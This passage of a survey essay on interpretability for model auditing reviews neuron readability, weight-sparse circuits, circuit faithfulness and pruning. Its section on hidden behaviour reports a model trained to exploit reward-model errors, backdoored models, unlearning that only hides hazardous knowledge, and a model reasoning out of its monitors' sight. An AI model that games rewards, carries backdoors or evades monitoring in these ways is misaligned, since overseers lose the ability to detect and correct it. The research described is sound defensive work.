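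The original architecture is much more open, because its code is public. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) reports that an outsider used the code to train a model of 25.3 million parameters on 100 million bytes of Polish text, then released the model publicly. The project aimed to show that the architecture trains and produces text in another language, and did not look for readable synapses. In the Hugging Face discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling*, Pathway's researchers said they planned to release the code for their synapse experiments. With that code and an open model, an outside team could pick synapses at random, silence them one at a time and measure how many have a function that a person can name.

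## Ordinary dense networks: how much can already be read

Nobody has yet described and tested a random sample of Dragon Hatchling's synapses, but in late 2026 researchers came closer to doing this with the neurons of ordinary language models. They could describe far more of them than earlier work had suggested. This makes it harder for modular designs to offer an advantage, because they help an auditor only if they are easier to read than the undivided networks already in use.

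Most of this work concerns the neurons in a model's MLP layers. These layers process each token separately and alternate with attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that runs through the whole model. An auditor who could read every MLP neuron would still have to work out what attention does.

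### Why single neurons looked unreadable

One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

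The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts was superposition. If that is right, the concepts sharing a neuron reveal almost nothing about its function. Researchers therefore studied sparse autoencoders instead of the neurons. An auditor who does the same must also check that the autoencoder is faithful to the original network before relying on findings about the autoencoder.

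Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread its evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work. Its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Adding later improvements to the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, but these neurons did not mix cars with unrelated things.

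The evidence Cammarata now rejects includes a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so nothing was stored there.

### One main job per pole

A neuron in many current language models multiplies two readings of its input:

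$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output}_i(x) = a_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Here $x$ is the input from the residual stream, and $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are lists of numbers fixed after training. The SiLU function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. If the gate reading is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76. If the second reading is 3, the activation is then about 5.3, and the neuron adds 5.3 times $w_i$ to the residual stream. If the second reading is −3, the neuron subtracts the same amount. With a gate reading of −5, the neuron changes the residual stream very little in either case.

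Cammarata counts positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they push the model in opposite directions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open dense model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were unexplained.

These figures depend on how strong an activation must be for the rater to count it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so a rater who counts weak activations will find more functions for it than one who ignores them. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% as a rough guide, included partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

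Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have started with one concept and expanded to related ones. Cammarata followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

This explanation is plausible, but it also gives raters more freedom, since an ingenious person can link almost any two concepts. This is a known danger in interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports that standard methods produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A useful control for the 90% figure would be to mix in neurons from an untrained copy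 of Qwen3-32B and have raters label all the neurons without knowing which network each came from.

Another safeguard is to test whether a description predicts anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random passages rarely mention ships, so even a description as broad as "ships" would pass for the Titanic neuron.

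A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. This reversed 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be restored. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. However, the results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model rather than a dense one, though Cammarata reports that the two types look roughly similar.

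### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron may respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense model, one neuron is active for prompts about a password-cracking tool and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

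*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, looks at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This finding is narrow, because a neuron could contribute one concept in a legal text and an unrelated one in a recipe without ever contributing both at once. Cammarata's 90% figure covers a pole's roles across many contexts, so the two results support each other only loosely. Shone and Dunlap's result is more useful to an auditor investigating a single bad answer.

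They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. An auditor could therefore use much the same dictionary of meanings throughout the model. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. An auditor can thus find neurons that look relevant to a fact, but silencing one of them will often change nothing, as in a neuromorphic design with built-in redundancy.

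Shone and Dunlap translated a neuron's output into words using a tool called the J-lens, which averages, over many positions in many texts, how a small change at one layer affects later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts this average, and they have built an improved version of the lens. Any errors in the lens also affect the 1% estimate.

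### The number of neurons behind one token

Readable neurons help less if each word depends on hundreds of thousands of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took that 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense:

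| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token rises about 20-fold.

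At one per second, a person would need more than three days without a break to read the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. An AI agent could read much faster, but it would also have to work out how the neurons combine, and they form about 41 billion pairs. An audit may need to cover even more neurons, because the 2.9% rise in loss is only an average, and rare behaviour might depend on some of the neurons that the test left out.

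Despite its title, the study doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, because it counts neurons without labelling them. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure. In another reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the methods work on the leading labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

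### Modules that nobody designed

Grouping neurons into modules would reduce the number of things to read. A dense network has no built-in modules, but training might create some, and they need not consist of whole neurons.

Suppose a network stores two quantities, A and B, in two neurons, with A + B in the first and A − B in the second. If A is 3 and B is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Later layers can recover A as half the sum of the neurons and B as half their difference. Setting the first neuron to zero damages both quantities, changing A to 1 and B to −1. But if an auditor sets the neurons to 1 and −1, A becomes 0 and B stays at 1. The two quantities are separate even though neither has its own neuron. Each occupies its own subspace, meaning a particular combination of neuron values.

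Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such subspaces in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The networks had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Their standard was double dissociation, which neuroscientists use to show that two functions are separable. It requires that removing one part harms the first function and spares the second, while removing another part does the reverse.

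The researchers divided each network in increasingly flexible ways and removed the part assigned to each task. A higher score means a cleaner double dissociation. Softplus and tanh are functions that turn a neuron's input into its output.

| How the network may be divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
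| Into subspaces at other angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An auditor who silenced neurons in the tanh network would have found no modules. Even a more thorough search for the best groups of neurons scored only 0.08. The subspaces existed, but this was a favourable case because the two tasks shared no computational requirements.

For larger networks the evidence is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for content and artistic style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The abstract describes these as dissociating under ablation, but the main experiments removed nothing and tested only whether similar items lie close together in each subspace. In the vision model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. With groups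 of whole neurons, the ratio was only 1.1. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. To show that, researchers would have to remove the content subspace and check that the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge texture.

The method also needs someone to name both functions in advance and supply examples that vary one while holding the other fixed. It can therefore confirm a suspected division but won't reveal a module nobody thought of. The search for Dragon Hatchling's currency synapse had a similar limit. Some of what the network uses for the tasks also lies outside both subspaces, where it appears to be shared or redundant.

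### Splitting a classifier into smaller ones

Beyond finding separate information inside a network, an engineer might ideally want to replace the network with several smaller ones, check each separately and rely on the results. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines when this is possible for a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several classes. As in Salatiello's modular model, each component scores the input for its own set of classes, and a final step combines the scores. The components must be smaller than the original network and must not overlap too much. Their combined prediction must nearly always match the original's close to its decision boundary, where a slight change in the input can change the predicted class.

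The boundary matters because ordinary accuracy can hide failures there. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 20 of them near the boundary. If the divided version disagrees with the original on ten of those 20 and no others, overall agreement is 99%, but agreement near the boundary is only 50%.

Lee and colleagues built components by learning which parts of the network to keep for each set of classes. To test them, they searched for inputs on which the original network barely preferred one class to another, and also sampled the rest of the input space. Transformer-based language classifiers largely passed, but vision models often failed. Where the division worked, formal verification tools, which are meant to prove properties of a network, could handle larger problems because each piece was smaller.

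The vision results are compatible with those for Swin-Base because the two studies divided different things. Saha and colleagues separated content from style at one layer, while Lee and colleagues tried to split an entire classifier by class. Separating content from style may be possible even if the features that distinguish a cat from a dog can't be separated. The good result for language is also limited to classification. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative has far fewer possible outputs than one that writes text, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can be divided in the same way.

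### Searching for hidden behaviour

An audit also has to uncover problems that nobody has described to the auditor. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, even if that meant exploiting the reward models' errors. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

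The result supports giving auditors more than black-box access. But it doesn't isolate the value of reading the network, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The exercise also didn't include a modular model for comparison, and Anthropic does not publish the architecture of its models.

Examining individual neurons may make hidden behaviour easier to find. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared open models neuron by neuron before and after further training. Other researchers had given these models backdoors or other unwanted traits. The further training mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. In Dragon Hatchling's joined translator, further training made earlier checks unreliable. In the models Shone and Dunlap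 studied, an auditor with the earlier weights could at least start with the neurons that had changed.

The approach needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model. If the model learned the unwanted behaviour during its original training, the auditor has no version without it to use for comparison. A developer might also decline to release the earlier weights.

Shone and Dunlap used the same comparison on models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who only asked questions might certify such a model as safe, while someone who found the right trigger could still extract the information. Neurons were better general detectors of harmful text than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. An auditor who has labelled examples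 of a known problem should therefore still train a classifier.

### From complete accounts to translations

The labs that invested most in working out how networks function have moved away from trying to explain them completely. Google DeepMind's team replaced ambitious reverse-engineering with work on specific safety problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

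The need to read internal activity has also become more urgent, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss more. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining every mechanism. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

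*Natural language autoencoders produce unsupervised explanations of LLM activations* introduces one such tool, which consists of two language models. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding accurate reconstruction. The activations come from the residual stream, so the tool describes what passes between a network's layers but does not explain the parts that produced it.

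A description can allow accurate reconstruction and still mislead a human reader, because the two models may come to use a phrase differently from how people use it. An auditor could test for this by changing one claim in the description, reconstructing the activations from the edited text and putting them back into the original model. For example, if the description says that the model suspects it is being tested, deleting that claim should make the model behave more as it does when it doesn't suspect a test.

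## Weight-sparse transformers: networks with most connections removed

Researchers can describe many of the neurons in a dense network, but each neuron still connects to thousands of others. In a weight-sparse transformer, developers force most of the weights to zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, so an auditor has far fewer connections to trace.

Sparse weights are different from sparse activity. In Dragon Hatchling, only about 5% of neurons may respond at a given moment, but any of them can influence any other through the broadcast. A zero weight, by contrast, rules out an interaction on every input. A forum note by one of the method's developers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this certainty the approach's big advantage and the expense of training its "terrible cost".

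### Training with one weight in a thousand

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return if its update is larger in magnitude than the smallest remaining weight in the matrix.

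All the weights are allowed to be nonzero at the start of training. The allowed share then falls linearly until halfway through training, when it reaches its final value, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also let only a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero. They left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, because its meaning is obvious and it means the sparse weights don't need to store those pairs.

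### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, to measure how readable the models were. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to each in a different way.

For each task they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. The search adjusts the switches to minimise

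$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes left on}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily each extra node counts. A switch has no intermediate positions, so the search uses a smooth curve in its place when working out which way to move it. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights joining the circuit's nodes) as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model could still do a task when the researchers switched off everything outside the circuit, but did very badly when they switched off only the circuit. By these two tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

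### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins at the token that opens the string, a parenthesis followed by a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to this token. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

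A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. In attention, each earlier token $j$ offers a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the current token supplies a query $q$. The head's output is an average of the values, weighted towards tokens whose keys match the query:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q k_m}}\, v_j.$$

The circuit uses the quote detector as the key, the quote-type classifier as the value, and a positive constant as the query. Suppose the text so far has 20 tokens, the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets $e^6/(e^6 + 19)$, or about 95.5%, of the attention weight. If the value there is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the output is about 0.955 or −0.955, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

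An auditor can follow this circuit from input to output, which nobody has managed for comparable behaviour in a large dense model. But its four main components (the two neurons, the key-and-query channel and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes on other text. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes against all the training text and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning. They are optimistic that someone could understand these components without starting from a task, because 41 edges are few enough to trace by hand.

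### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold to this measure, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the measure is above it.

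An average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose, as a simplification, that the circuit classifies a list as nested when its score is above 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets scores 2/10 = 0.2, and a flat list with one bracket scores 0.1, so the circuit classifies both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list's score has also fallen to 0.1, and the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

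Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete model, which wrongly used a single bracket on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is the study's best evidence that reading a circuit helps an auditor, who could have found a rare failure without happening to encounter it in a test set.

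Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they had chosen because they looked simple. In the bracket circuit, they removed some parts that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

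### Circuits that the full model does not use

Small circuits are useful to an auditor only if they reflect how the model actually works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. In two of three language tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. In the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

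Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening about a boy, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one about a girl. No story continues like this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. The difference in size is some reassurance, but choosing which nodes to switch off can evidently create a behaviour the model never had, so finding a circuit doesn't prove that the model uses it.

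Nodes could also function differently when the rest of the network was switched off. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not. In another, an attention head attended evenly to the text, whereas in the full model it focused on the name.

The most serious problem for an auditor was that many of the circuits found by the search behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. All the examples used in the search paired a boy with a girl, so two rules fitted them equally well: match the first name's gender, or use the opposite of the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the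 search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs followed only the second rule and failed on same-gender names. An auditor who trusted one of them would have predicted errors that the model doesn't make.

Part of the cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before later parts of the model use it. Suppose 50 nodes each push the answer 0.1 in the right direction, for a total of 5, in a stream of size 10. A circuit that keeps only five of the nodes pushes by 0.5, but if the stream has also shrunk to size 1, the push is as strong as before after rescaling. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They also handled same-gender names better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

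Some of this may be due to Drori's choice to set the switched-off nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used. Drori now suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. In Drori's view, the results show flaws in how researchers extract circuits and have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

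Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that an auditor can replace any supposedly irrelevant node's activity with its activity on other text, not just with its average, without changing the result. The bracket circuit withstands Drori's criticism better than it would if low task loss were the only evidence for it, because predictions based on it also held in the full model.

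### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post who had seen similar failures elsewhere offered another explanation. A search can remove important parts in combinations whose effects cancel. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three parts, with A contributing 3, B contributing 2 and C contributing −2:

| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| B only | 1 |
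| C only | 5 |

Removing B and C together leaves the output unchanged, so a search for the smallest circuit would keep only A. But B and C each affect the output, and their effects might not cancel on another input. Removing everything outside a circuit at once can therefore miss parts whose effects cancel, while removing transistors one at a time, as in the 6502 experiment, could miss parts that can replace each other.

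The proposed remedy is to remove different subsets of the supposedly unimportant parts. An auditor can test every combination of B and C, but 20 parts have more than a million combinations. The auditor can then sample them at random or use an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the subset whose removal does the most harm. If removing even the worst subset does little harm, the parts outside the circuit probably don't matter for that task. With enough freedom, the adversary could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit, so the commenter's team makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

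Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. On any text, the output should depend on only a few pieces and stay roughly the same whichever of the others an adversary removes. Many of the pieces were easy to interpret, and the researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

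In the attention layers, a typical piece of the model's computation was spread across several heads, the divisions that the model's designers built in. An auditor who inspected each head separately would therefore have seen only part of a typical function.

### Testing single weights on all kinds of text

Another way around the problem is to study when each weight matters across a model's ordinary text, without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is a digit". The rule is a small program, so a computer can check it throughout the text.

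Two scores show how well a rule fits. Let $L_0$ be the normal prediction loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ the loss when the weight is restored only where the rule holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is restored only where the rule does not hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

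Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only on digits brings the loss down to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere except on digits brings the loss down only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The final score is the lower of recovery and one minus the inverse. Both are 0.9 here, so the weight passes the threshold of 0.75.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected any rule that covered more than half the text, because a rule that applied to every token would score perfectly without explaining anything. They tested the remaining rules on text that the rule-writing model had not seen. For the strictest measure, which they call robust, a weight had to pass reliably on average across ten separate samples. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

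| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Robust over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a robust description. The ranking of the four models is more dependable than the percentages, because changing the language model that wrote the rules moved some rates by up to about 30 percentage points but left the order the same.

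Examining individual weights can also reveal more than labeling the whole neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights mattering for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A rule's score can depend heavily on which tokens the rule can use. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

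The low figures for dense models are consistent with the finding that most of their neurons may have one main function. A neuron in a dense model adds up thousands of small contributions, and the total can have a clear meaning even if no single contribution does.

The unexplained weights matter more to an auditor. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust description. Some of these have almost no effect. Others may have roles that the rules can't express, such as tracking whether a phrase refers to a person, so the rates of described weights are a lower bound. But even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter have a robust description, so an auditor can't assume that the rest are harmless.

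A weight that passes the test is also only partly explained, because the rule specifies when the weight matters but not what it computes. The test removes one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that compensate for each other.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form regular blocks, so a sparse model must run either on the fast units, where most of the operations multiply by zero, or on the slower ones.

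Gao and colleagues say a special chip would not fully solve this, because it would need room for wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit. Mead identified a similar problem in brains, where long wires leave no room for anything else unless most connections are short. But sparse training keeps the largest weights wherever they are, without favouring short connections.

The other limit is size. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still lists this as an open problem. Even the small language model that IBM ran on NorthPole has three billion weights. Gao and colleagues think training a leading model with sparse weights is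 infeasible, and hope instead to learn from small sparse models what to look for in large dense ones.

The researchers also trained a sparse model beside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal signals into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. The work is preliminary, but if it scales, an auditor could study one narrow behaviour of a dense model, such as deception, without having to make the whole model sparse.

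Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found a cheaper way to get sparse connections from a model that already exists. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices,

$$W \approx AB,$$

which inserts a row of intermediate units, each with a few inputs and a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 this way and adjusted the remaining values. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. It took 20.6 million tokens of text, against 2.9 billion for the sparse training.

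The circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, the factored model's circuits were necessary, but the sparse-trained model's were not, since switching them off barely hurt its performance or even improved it. This is only mild evidence against sparse training, because about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the advantages of sparse training may appear only at extreme sparsity.

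Some researchers make other parts of the model sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once and reports that most of the resulting neurons respond to a single concept. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparser in existing models without raising their loss, but warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

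### Pruning a vision model after training

The simplest shortcut is to train an ordinary dense network and then delete, or prune, most of its weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes image classifiers easier to interpret. Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from the vision transformer DeiT-III, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. Because further training itself changes a network, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same extra training as a control.

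The wiring became more modular. Zhang measured how much more cleanly the wiring divided into groups than a shuffled version of the same weights. The difference rose from 0.27 in the original to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed, while the control stayed at 0.27.

Pruning did not make the decisions simpler. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's own judgement of whether an image belonged to the class. To answer Drori's objection about layer normalisation, Zhang prevented it from amplifying the remaining nodes, which could have made the pruned models' circuits look smaller than the original's. Zhang also compared only circuits that matched their models equally well. The original model's circuits used 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the pruned models' used between 15.6% and 15.9%. Circuits for different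 classes also overlapped at least as much as in the original model.

Zhang scored how well important neurons near the output distinguished one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and retraining. The extra training explains the drop, since the unpruned control scored even lower, at 0.773. If anything, pruning reversed part of the drop. Without the control, pruning would have seemed to make the neurons less specific.

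Zhang also tested whether the model needed the weights in these circuits. In a copy pruned by 70% with no further training, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the circuit's weights undid 93% of the drop in the probability the model gave the right class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore contained weights that each class depended on, even though pruning had not made the circuits smaller.

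How researchers measure circuit size affects the comparison with OpenAI's result. Zhang's pruned circuits were also about three to nine times smaller than the originals when measured by number of weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. OpenAI's 16-fold figure also counts edges, so having fewer weights overall may explain part of it. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse-trained models on most tasks.

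Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity limit can organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning deletes weights after the network has learned its computation. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

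## Mixture-of-experts models: modules chosen by a router

A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of dense weights, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. This kind of sparsity saves computing power, unlike that of a weight-sparse transformer. Developers adopted the design for this reason, and it is now common in large models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis all used it.

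Unlike a dense network, a mixture-of-experts model has parts with fixed boundaries, which give an auditor a place to start. The designers choose the number and size of the experts, but training determines what each expert does and which tokens it receives.

### From router scores to output

The experts replace the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer, while the attention layers stay undivided. At each of these layers, a small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, selects the few experts with the largest shares, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

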